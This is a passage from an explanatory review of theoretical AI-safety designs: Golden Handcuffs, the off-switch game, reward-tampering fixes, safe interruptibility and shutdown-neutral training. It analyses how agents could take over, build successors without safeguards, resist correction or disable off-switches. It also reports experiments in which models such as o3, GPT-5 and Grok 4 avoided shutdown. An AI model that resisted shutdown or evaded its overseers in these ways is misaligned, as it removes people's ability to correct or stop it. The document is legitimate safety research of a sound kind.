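1. Take any program that fits the history so far, and any second program that halts at exactly this moment. A fixed piece of code, i bits long, combines them. It makes the first program's predictions until the second one halts, and then predicts a reward of −L for ever.
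2. The combined programs have made the same predictions as the originals up to now, so nothing the agent has seen counts against them. Together, they have at least 2^(−i) · M of the agent's total belief.
3. The agent therefore gives permanent loss, starting now, a probability of at least 2^(−i) · M. No policy can have an expected value above 1 − (L + 1) · 2^(−i) · M.
4. If M is at least 2^(i+1)/(L + 1), this value is −1 or lower, and a mentor takes the step. So C′ is 2^(i+1).
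5. The same calculation works with the agent's next action added to the history. An action that would make M this large has a value of −1 or lower. The optimising policy acts only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it never picks such an action.

Programs that switch behaviour after a new event also played a role earlier, when a reward maximiser exploited a Bayesian imitator. They made the imitator allow almost anything. In this case the programs switch to permanent loss, which makes the agent afraid of the event.

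Now let E be an event that some program can recognise, and let K(E) be the length of the shortest such program. "Stop the first time E happens" is only slightly longer than K(E), so when E first happens, M is at least 2^(−K(E)), up to a constant factor. This gives the corollary:

if L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C), the optimising policy never triggers E before a mentor does

C is a constant that doesn't depend on E, L or the history. For example, if K(E) + C is 30 bits, an L of about 1.1 billion is enough. The corollary also covers every other event that is no harder to describe, including ones nobody has thought of.

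Like the pessimistic agent, this agent therefore never takes an action that no mentor would take, but this result holds only if the mentors are themselves short programs. A human mentor is unlikely to have a short description.

### What a useful level of protection costs

To cover an event that takes 1,000 bits to describe, L must be above 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. The earlier example used an L of one million, which is just under 2²⁰, so the corollary covers only events for which K(E) + C is below 20 bits, and C alone may be more than that. The figure of 7 billion handovers therefore applies to an agent with essentially no proven protection against takeover.

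The requirement on L is also a bound. The proof counts only the most convenient programs that predict permanent loss. The agent's prior contains others, so a smaller L might work in practice, though nobody knows how much smaller.

A second cost doesn't depend on how loose the proof is. Ebtekar and Cohen's full corollary says that the optimising policy can trigger E for the nth time only if

n · log₂²(n + 1) > L / 2^(K(E)+C)

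This applies to every event, even the trivial one of the agent taking a step, which happens for the nth time at step n. If L is large enough to protect against a 1,000-bit event, the inequality fails for this trivial event until roughly step 2⁹⁸⁰. The mentors have to make every choice until then, so the agent would never act on its own in any realistic lifetime.

Designers can also start from the number of actions the mentors are willing to choose and calculate which events the proven protection can cover. If the mentors choose the first million actions, it can cover only events whose descriptions are at most about 29 bits longer than that of the trivial event. With a trillion actions, the limit rises to about 50 bits. A takeover defined by a human judge's answer would take far too many bits to describe. A simple rule about where the agent may send messages might be short enough, although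 even a short program in an ordinary programming language takes hundreds of bits.

The same inequality also has a benefit, since a larger L requires more precedents before the optimising policy can cause an event. For Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, a single precedent could remove the protection against an event. Here, if L is 1,000 times the minimum for some event, mentors must cause it 36 times before the policy can cause it at all. One accident with a sheet of paper in front of the camera would therefore not be enough to permit the agent to cover the camera.

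### Comparison with the pessimistic agent

| | Pessimistic agent (2020) | Golden Handcuffs (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How it chooses a plan | Best worst case among the more probable world-models | Highest average value, with rewards as low as −L |
| Does it need a model of the mentor? | Yes | No |
| Performance | Matches the mentor in the limit, with no rate | Average squared shortfall shrinks roughly like T^(−1/3) |
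| Requests for help | Probability falls to zero, with no rate | About T^(2/3) · ln T steps, plus a limited number of safety handovers |
| Safety guarantee | Probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c · w) | Certain if L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C) |
| Events covered | Those a fast enough program can recognise | Those any program can recognise |

Golden Handcuffs is simpler than the pessimistic agent because its optimising policy is a standard Bayesian reward maximiser, which doesn't need a worst-case search. Golden Handcuffs changes the range of rewards and adds two rules for handing over control.

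The safety guarantee is also simpler. The 2020 proof relies on a modified copy of the true world-model, so its bound includes that model's prior weight, w. Ebtekar and Cohen's proof modifies all the programs that fit the history at once, so it needs neither a probability of failure nor a value for w. The safety guarantee would hold even if the true world were not among those the agent considers, but the performance theorem would not.

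Both designs pay exponentially for protection against more complex events.

Neither is a practical algorithm. The optimising policy in Golden Handcuffs can't be computed even with unlimited time, and no program can always decide whether the safety handover should occur. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest limiting the agent to fast programs, as in the 2020 design, but expect the result to be very slow. They also write that experiments will be needed to find out whether there is a useful balance between performance and safety for real tasks.

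### Good surprises and bad inheritances

The agent can't tell a good new event from a bad one. Suppose a factory has never gone a month without a defective part, and no mentor is skilled enough to achieve this. "A month has passed without a defect" takes few bits to describe, so an agent with a large L won't be the first to bring it about. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that when reaching a level of performance would be such an event, the agent can't reach it unless a mentor does so first.

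The agent can still do complicated things that no mentor has done, as long as they don't add up to something simple and new. For example, almost every long sentence it writes is unprecedented, but most take many bits to specify, so writing one is not a simple event. But many of the results people most want from an advanced AI are simple to state, such as the first cure for a disease. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that they are safe. The people who build the mentors would then have to solve part of the problem of building a safe, capable agent.

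The mentors must also never cause the bad event themselves. This is hard because they take over in situations they didn't create. A pilot who would never put a plane into a steep dive may still crash if someone hands over the controls in the middle of one. As in the coin-flip example, a mentor could complete the event by acting normally, without violating the guarantee. Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers need to study whether mentors can avoid bad events under these conditions.

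If a simple catastrophic event happens for the first time, the agent immediately hands control to a mentor, who can then take precautions, including shutting the agent down. This helps if the event is an early warning, such as an unauthorised login, but does little if the event is itself a takeover.

### Successors without the handcuffs

As mentioned earlier, Ebtekar and Cohen's agent might build a successor that lacks the Golden Handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

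The agent could build a second agent without the handover rule even if it had no wish to escape its mentors. Its optimising policy plans as if no mentor will ever take over, so by its own calculations it gains nothing from evading a handover. But a second agent could be useful for ordinary reasons, such as doing more work at once. The original would have some reason to make its successor avoid large losses, because it fears those losses itself. It would have no such reason to copy the handover rule, because that rule plays no part in its plans.

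Researchers on corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction and shutdown, have treated this as a separate requirement for years. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, recounts that Nate Soares and colleagues asked in their 2015 list of requirements that a corrigible agent also make any new agents corrigible. Hudson calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. Without the recursion, a safe successor could build an unsafe one.

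Hudson's definition assumes a known set of actions that create agents without this property. In practice, identifying those actions may be the hardest part. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related limit, that no program can correctly decide, for every possible hacked agent, whether it is safe. The question becomes decidable if it covers only a fixed number of future steps.

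The same difficulty applies to an arbitrary successor and creates a gap in the Golden Handcuffs guarantee. The corollary covers only events that a program can recognise, and "the agent has just started an unsafe successor" may not be one. Designers could use a broader event that is easy to check, such as starting any program that isn't on an approved list. The mentors would then also have to avoid starting unlisted programs, which rules out a lot of ordinary software work. The agent could also start a successor by sending a message that persuades someone else to run it, so the list would have to cover more than the agent's own computer.

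### Work since April 2026

The main follow-up effort is at AIXI Labs, a London non-profit that studies AI risks and safety methods through variants of AIXI. Its core team is Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and Ebtekar. The lab describes its approach to safer agents as heavily inspired by Cohen's work on conservative versions of AIXI. It plans to develop the theory further and adapt the most promising designs to agents built on language models.

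The practical work is at an early stage. In a job notice, AIXI Labs says a new researcher would help build its experimental capability "essentially from scratch". In the announcement, the lab says success with practical versions seems plausible only if superintelligence is somewhat further away and alignment turns out to be easy, and that it can't be sure of either. It still sees value in building them, partly because researchers could then attack their own safeguards and find subtler failures.

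The choice of AIXI as a model is controversial. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* notes that researchers in agent foundations, the theory of idealised agents, often use AIXI as a negative example, and names Cohen as an exception. A commenter on the lab's announcement argued that AIXI solves the wrong problem. The commenter said that developers use reward as a signal to bring about the behaviour they want, and that they have settled on pretraining followed by reinforcement learning in short episodes because this makes the signal fairly reliable. On this view, a theory that treats reward as the thing to maximise tells us little about the systems developers build. The lab told another commenter that it would not advocate training language models to be more like AIXI, and would if anything argue against it.

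This objection is more serious for the optimising policy than for the handover rule. Golden Handcuffs makes an agent cautious by giving it a reason to avoid −L, which works only if the agent chooses actions by their expected reward. A network that has learned habits, or some other goal, may have no such reason. Developers could still give it a separate predictor that hands control to a mentor in unfamiliar situations. But the safety theorem would no longer apply, because its proof depends on both the agent's beliefs and the agent's decision rule.

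## Removing the motive to tamper or to resist shutdown

An agent attempting a takeover would probably interfere with its reward and stop people from switching it off. Some designs remove the motive for one of these steps without otherwise limiting what the agent pursues. They don't require a short horizon or a mentor, but an agent with no motive to tamper may still seek control of other things.

### Finding a motive in a diagram

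Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for an agent's motives with causal influence diagrams. These have squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show which quantities can affect which others, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. (The theorem about MONA's incentives used a diagram of this kind.)

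An agent has a reason to influence something only if it can affect that thing and the thing can affect what the agent maximises. In the diagram, this requires a chain of arrows from a square to a diamond. Suppose the reward function is a program on a nearby computer. An ordinary reinforcement learner then has two such chains:

action → state of the world → reward

action → reward function → reward

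Designers want the agent to use only the first path. If they can break the second, which runs through the reward function, the agent has no reason to tamper with that function, however capable it is. The diagram can't prove that an agent has a motive to tamper, because an arrow shows only that one thing can affect another.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. An agent tampers with the reward function if it improperly changes the program that calculates the reward, or the feedback that trains this program. It tampers with the inputs if it gives the unchanged program false information. For example, a self-driving car might use a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination.

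### Judging the future by today's reward function

In the paper's running example, an agent moves around a small grid and can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially gives 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond by mistake. If the agent walks through the user's square, the user corrects the reward function. Two other squares let the agent itself switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between 1 and −1.

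| In the goal area | Reward at the start | Reward after the user's correction | Reward after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both payments to 1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. The repair, which goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves, is to make the agent judge future states by the reward function it has now. Let Sₜ be the state at step t and Θₜ the reward function in force at that step. At step k, the ordinary agent maximises

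R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

and the repaired agent maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

This is current-reward-function optimisation. By the starting function, one rock and one diamond are worth 0 together, even if tampering would make the agent receive 2, so a larger payment is no longer a reason to tamper. However, there is a longer chain that still ends in something the agent cares about:

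action → later reward function → the agent's own later actions → state of the world → value by today's function

If the user corrects the reward function, the agent will collect diamonds from then on, and the current function gives a reward of −1 for each one. An agent that takes this into account avoids the user, leaves the two switches alone and keeps collecting rocks. It has an incentive to protect a faulty reward function from the people trying to fix it, even though it has no incentive to inflate its reward.

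A second version of the agent also breaks the longer chain. It plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later actions, so the prospect of a correction doesn't affect its plans. In the example, the user stands on the agent's direct route. The agent doesn't detour, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds as intended. The agent also has no reason to seek a correction, so if the user had stood in a far corner, it would have kept collecting rocks.

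Everitt and colleagues show that this version has no motive to influence its reward function if that function scores only the state of the world and is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The agent must also be able to apply the reward function to states it imagines. A learned reward model stored as a program allows this, but a person typing in rewards does not, since the agent can only predict what that person will type.

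Such an agent could still take over, because control over the world is useful for collecting diamonds. It would have reason to seize a diamond mine and to keep people from emptying the goal area. It would also have reason to guard its power supply, because it ignores changes to its reward function but not the loss of its ability to act. Everitt and colleagues say that their designs do not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function.

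### False inputs

In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. Judging the future by today's reward function doesn't help here, because the function is the same as before and counts the pictures as diamonds.

In principle, designers could make the reward depend on everything the agent has seen and done, and give it only if the agent has followed one correct policy throughout. But if they knew that policy, they could simply program it. A more practical idea, from Bill Hibbard, is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world rather than to the camera image. An agent that remembers taping a picture of a diamond to its lens doesn't believe it is looking at a real diamond.

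The reward function must then decode those beliefs correctly. A belief state may be a list of numbers such as (0.9, 0.1), and the same list can mean the opposite in a differently trained model. An agent that could alter its predictive model might therefore change what it is rewarded for. The motive to do so disappears if the agent plans as though its current model will stay in use, and the same approach works for the reward function.

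It doesn't make the first reading correct, though. If the image and the diamonds always match in the training cases, the reward function may learn to respond to beliefs about the image. The agent would then have the same reason as before to put a picture in front of the camera. Cohen and colleagues' ambiguity between the box and the camera would now be in the reward function instead of the agent.

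### Interruptions that leave no trace in what the agent learns

An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid its off-switch without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors. These interruptions lower the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside. If it could disable its off-switch, it might learn to do that instead.

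"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. When the operator presses the button, the agent switches to a fixed interruption policy, such as standing still. An agent that always stopped in some situation could never learn what to do there, so at first it switches only with some probability, which rises towards 1 over time. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually acts as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again.

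Whether a learning algorithm has this property depends on how it estimates value. Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic algorithms that keep a table of values Q(s, a), one for each action a in each state s. After every step, both move the entry for the last action towards a target. If r is the reward and s′ is the next state, the targets are

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over all actions a′

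Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next

Orseau and Armstrong's example amounts to an agent choosing between two rooms. In the first room, the agent can earn 0.9 a step by staying, or earn 1 by moving to the second. In the second room, its best action also earns 1, but the operator interrupts it at least half the time, and it then earns 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, staying in the first room is worth 1.8. Using the second room is worth 2 without interruptions and less than 1.75 with them.

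Sarsa learns the lower figure because its targets include the actions that the operator forces on the agent. The agent therefore stays in the first room, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning learns the value 2 because its target uses the best available action, whatever the operator made the agent do. Sarsa can match this with a small change to its target, which uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one when the operator interrupts.

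The theorem for Q-learning assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Nothing in such a world is irreversible, so it contains no takeovers. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an ideal agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. That agent never stops exploring, taking random actions for longer and longer stretches. Such exploration makes asymptotically optimal agents dangerous, so this agent may be easy to interrupt and still stumble into a catastrophe.

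They were also unsure whether the property extends to algorithms that adjust a policy directly. The simple training rule described earlier works this way, as do the usual methods for training language models with rewards.

Safe interruptibility removes a bias against being stopped, which is all it was designed to do. A safely interruptible agent learns to seize the reward channel if doing so would earn the most reward if it were never interrupted. People can still stop the agent if the button works and they press it in time.

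### People who trust the button

Even the narrower aim, an agent with no reason to care whether anyone presses the button, is harder to achieve than the definition suggests. The definition leaves out only the button's effect on the agent, but the people in the agent's environment also react to the button.

Suppose engineers press the button to stop the robot whenever they want to work on it, and sometimes remove its fastest motor. They go near it only because they trust the button to keep it still. The robot's estimates leave out the time it spends stopped but include the effect of losing the motor. It learns that a press tends to come before a loss of reward, however well it acts afterwards, so it has a reason to prevent presses, perhaps by locking the door or hiding the remote control. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent that plays dead has a similar reason to guard against its operators.

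The assumption that the reward function is private has the same weakness. Everitt and colleagues point out that if other people can see the function, the agent may want to change the function to convince them that the agent will cooperate. An off-switch can hardly be private in this sense, since people usually press one because they want to do something next.

### A robot that isn't sure what people want

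A different approach gives the agent a positive reason to keep its off-switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is trying to do what a human wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot has a plan whose value to the human is U. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

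Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10, while the human knows which value is correct and never makes a mistake.

| The robot's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the plan and wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |

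Waiting is best for the robot because the human stops the plan only if it is bad, which makes the off-switch a useful source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

When the robot is sure of its goal, it learns nothing from whether the human presses the switch. If it is certain the plan is worth 10, waiting for a human who never makes mistakes is also worth 10, so it gains nothing by waiting. If the human presses the switch by mistake one time in twenty, waiting is worth only 9.5, and the robot should disable the switch. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't let the child switch it off.

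Between these extremes, whether the robot should wait depends on how often the human errs. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, then waiting in the example is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting at once if e is below 0.4. In general, when the robot thinks the plan is more likely good than bad, it should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99.9 percent sure of its plan waits only for a human who errs less than once in a thousand. The protection therefore weakens as the robot learns, and designers can't solve this just by keeping the robot uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants lowers the value it produces, and that the loss grows when it has more plans to choose from.

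Later work has relaxed the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows the robot any beliefs and the human any pattern of mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the robot know things that the human doesn't, and finds that even a robot assisting a perfectly rational human then sometimes avoids being switched off. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less. These results matter because an agent capable of taking over would probably know much that its overseers don't.

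An agent that plays the game perfectly could still take over if it became confident enough that it knows what is good for people and would make fewer mistakes than they would. In the original game, the robot's only source of information is the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, consult those sources, and only then decide whether the plan is worthwhile. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent that learns its goal from people has a motive to get more information from them, by forceful interrogation if necessary.

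The more basic limitation is that the robot wants to serve the human from the outset. A reward maximiser may not, so a design that works for an agent with the wrong goals would be valuable.

### No preference about when it ends

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to be neutral about when people shut them down. A trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. The agent should have preferences between trajectories that last equally long, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always picks it and lacks a preference if it picks at random. Such an agent would choose randomly between a short trajectory and a long one, then do as well as it could in the time it had.

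Real choices usually involve probabilities. Thornley proves that the lack of preference, together with some other conditions, makes the agent ignore the probabilities of the different lengths. In the simplest case, it adds up what it expects to achieve at each possible length and picks the option with the highest sum. The table shows a made-up example.

| Option | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected score | Sum of scores |
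|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 2 | 10 | 50% | 6 | 12 |
| Guard the switch | 1 | 9 | 10% | 8.2 | 10 |

An ordinary agent guards the shutdown switch because this makes a long run more likely. The neutral agent acts as if nothing it does can affect when it is shut down. It leaves the switch alone because guarding it would lose a point whether shutdown came early or late.

The agent might also have the option of taking over the factory, which would score 0 if shutdown came early and 20 if it came late. The sum is 20, so the neutral agent takes over. It does this for what it can achieve in a long run, not to make a long run more likely. The agent won't give up any score to keep people from pressing the button, so they can stop the takeover if they notice it soon enough. But the takeover might put the button out of their reach as a side effect, without the agent giving up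 any score for it. Neutrality also applies only to when the agent stops, so the agent could still have a reason to prevent retraining that leaves it running for just as long.

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward scheme for this, called DReST (for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories"). The agent repeats the same small task many times, without being able to remember or observe which lengths it chose before. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

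λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here k is the number of available lengths, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length as now, and m is the most it could have collected at that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or step on a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. Dividing by m makes each coin worth 1, so the longer run doesn't in itself earn more. If λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the short run in the first two rounds, then in the third round the short run earns 0.9 and the long run about 1.11. The reward is higher for whichever length the agent has chosen less often. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between the two lengths, and its best policy is to choose each one half the time.

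The 2024 experiments used very simple agents, each trained in a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new grids. They measured usefulness as the share of the coin value available at the agent's chosen length that it collected, and neutrality as the randomness of its choice of length, which is 1 bit when two lengths are equally likely. In a revised version from June 2026, they also trained two open language models on multiple-choice questions and tested them on kinds of task not used in training.

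| Agent | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent, PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
| Grid agent, A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.944 | 1.000 | 0.709 | 0.999 |

The grid agents trained with DReST were less useful than ordinary agents on the grids they trained on but more useful on new grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising the training grids.

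The more relevant test measured whether the language models would accept lower scores to influence their own shutdown. In each question, one option made a long run more likely and raised the expected score, but lowered the score at every run length. According to *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, training reduced the average probability of choosing this option from 62 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 percent for Llama. A fully neutral agent would never choose it, but after training it was almost never either model's most likely answer, whereas before training it had been for more than half of the questions.

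Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length, although a neutral agent should have done it. It may have learned something closer to "leave shutdown alone" than to neutrality, which is arguably safer but isn't the behaviour the theorem describes. In an earlier test, a smaller Llama model answered questions that offered a chance to influence a human overseer, and training cut the rate at which it chose to do so from 91 to 47 percent. All these models were answering questions about shutdown and had no means to resist it.

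### Is neutrality worth its price?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that a neutral agent gives up too much reward. In the example with two coins, an ordinary agent always presses the delay button and collects 4. A neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 3 on average. If the second coin were worth 400, the neutral agent would still press only half the time and would average 201. With ten possible lengths and all the value in the longest, it would get about a tenth of what was available. DReST's measure of usefulness leaves out this loss because it compares the agent only with what was possible at the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense too, but nobody has yet tested this.

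Thorstad also doubts that resistance to shutdown is serious enough to justify these drawbacks. He discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and went on to later problems between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction put shutdown before everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that explaining exactly how to allow the shutdown eliminated resistance in the three models they tried.

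This suggests that those models, all from 2025, were mostly trying to finish a task under conflicting instructions. It is weaker evidence about an agent that understands the instruction perfectly and has a goal it could not achieve if shut down. Thorstad replies to the worry about such an agent by arguing, along the lines of the off-switch game, that an agent that cares about what people want would take an urgent shutdown request as a sign that something was badly wrong. That may well be true, but neutrality is supposed to be a failsafe for agents that have learned the wrong goals. Its supporters expect neutrality to be easier to train than good goals, because the length of a run is easy to observe and reward accurately, but they have not yet compared the two.

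In the online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a reply concedes that neutrality by itself doesn't stop an agent from creating successors if they would help it at every possible trajectory length. The reply adds that exact copies would also be neutral, and that an agent training a capable successor without this property would face its own alignment problem. A neutral agent also wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice. But a successor might go unnoticed even if nobody tried to hide it, for instance among the many programs that a software agent routinely starts.

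## Building these agents from neural networks and checking the result

Nobody can run the pessimistic agent, Golden Handcuffs, or the cautious imitator as their theorems describe them, because each has to weigh an enormous or infinite list of programs. Building one from neural networks means replacing up to three parts with something a computer can calculate.

| Part | In the theory | With neural networks |
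|---|---|---|
| The plausible hypotheses | Programs that fit the history, with shorter ones usually weighted more | A few trained networks, or every setting of one network that fits the data |
| The worst case | The lowest value under any plausible hypothesis, or a small probability of −L | The lowest score in the group, or a network trained to look for bad outcomes |
| Novelty | How short a program can pick out this moment | Disagreement between networks, or distance from the training data |

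Much of the practical work is on reward models, networks that developers train on human preferences to score a language model's answers. An answer that the reward model scores too highly is like a plan whose dangers the agent hasn't discovered.

### Ensembles of reward models

The simplest approach is to train several networks and treat them as the set of plausible hypotheses. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with 25 reward models for each task and network size. They pretrained five copies of a language model from different random starting points, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data. The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar examples. The largest ones averaged 71.4 percent accuracy at predicting which of two summaries people preferred, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different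 pretraining each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

A pessimistic agent needs this kind of disagreement, and it helped. When five separately pretrained models chose the summaries together, their choice beat the original model's summary 90 percent of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3 percent for five models that shared their pretraining and 85.3 percent for a single model. Taking the lowest of the five scores, which is closest to Cohen and Hutter's rule, generally worked worse than taking the average.

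The ensembles failed when all five members made the same mistake. For example, after training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8 percent in the human data. Summaries doubled in length, and models trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimisation pushes a language model towards answers far from that data.

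The same thing happened in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), where several language models judged answers to school maths problems. Accuracy improved at first, then fell with longer training while the judges' combined score kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when the members of an ensemble share a bias, adding more members only brings the trained model closer to the one that the biased average reward would produce.

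### Why agreement proves little

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that an ensemble can't detect a shared error from its own scores. Suppose each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus that judge's error:

score = quality + error

If the true quality is lower by some amount and every judge's error is higher by the same amount, the scores and the disagreements between judges stay the same. Finding this shared error requires evidence about quality from outside the scores.

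Adding judges also helps less than one might expect. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 and a hundred are worth 1.98. An outside judge has errors of its own, which look exactly like an error that the whole ensemble shares. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend two outside checks with unrelated errors, such as an exact verifier and a judge from outside the ensemble. That is feasible for maths, but nobody has an exact verifier for "this plan won't end in a takeover".

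An ensemble may also lack the hypothesis that matters for takeover. In the earlier example of the pessimistic agent, the dangerous hypothesis was a copy of the true world-model in which rewards stop forever after some new event. Its weight was at most about one in a million. Even if the members of an ensemble were random draws from the ideal agent's beliefs, it would take about three million of them for a 95 percent chance of including that copy. Real ensembles are less varied than this, because training pushes every member towards a good fit and nothing pushes any of them to predict that rewards will be normal until someone covers the camera and zero afterwards.

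### Searching for the worst hypothesis

Instead of hoping that a random sample includes the bad hypothesis, developers can train a network to find it. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, do this for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. They count a world-model as plausible if it stays close to the best-fitting model on the recorded data:

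average over the records of (total variation distance from the best fit)² ≤ ξ

The designer chooses ξ. This condition doesn't restrict what the model predicts for actions missing from the records, so it can predict disaster there.

Training alternates between two steps. First the policy learns to earn more reward in sequences that the world-model generates, then the world-model learns to make low-value outcomes more likely while still predicting the records. The second step uses nearly the same rule as ordinary policy training, but it changes the probabilities of outcomes instead of actions, to lower expected value instead of raising it.

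If the search finds the worst plausible model, and the true world is among the models considered, then with high probability the agent's policy does about as well as any policy that the records cover. The guarantee is weaker for policies that the records cover poorly. If a good policy spends a tenth of its time in situations that make up a thousandth of the records, the limit on how far the agent falls short of that policy can be ten times larger.

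RAMBO's set of plausible models can include the dangerous copy if the event is missing from the records and the network can represent it. But the training method only moves gradually towards worse models, and it imagines short sequences that start from recorded situations, so it could easily miss a disaster that takes many steps. Rigter and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on D4RL, a standard set of offline benchmarks, but these measure performance, not the avoidance of rare catastrophes. Cohen recommended their paper on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He had been trying to build a pessimistic agent with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, and called it "tricky".

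Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, apply a similar idea to language models. They start with an ordinary reward model and then repeat three steps:

1. Sample 64 answers from the language model and pick the one that the reward model scores highest.
2. Lower its score relative to the score of a typical answer.
3. Correct the reward model wherever this makes it worse at predicting the human preferences in the data.

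An overrated answer loses its high score because no human judgement supports that score, while a good answer tends to keep its score because lowering it would make the predictions worse.

They then trained a small language model, Pythia-1b, to write summaries. The table shows how often another language model preferred Pythia's summaries to human-written ones.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty | KL divergence without the penalty |
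|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the penalty, training on the ordinary reward failed badly, while training on the pessimistic reward worked and scored 40.8 percent. That is hardly better than the 40.2 percent that developers already get from an ordinary reward with a penalty. The pessimistic method did better at writing positive film reviews, scoring 98.3 against 91.8.

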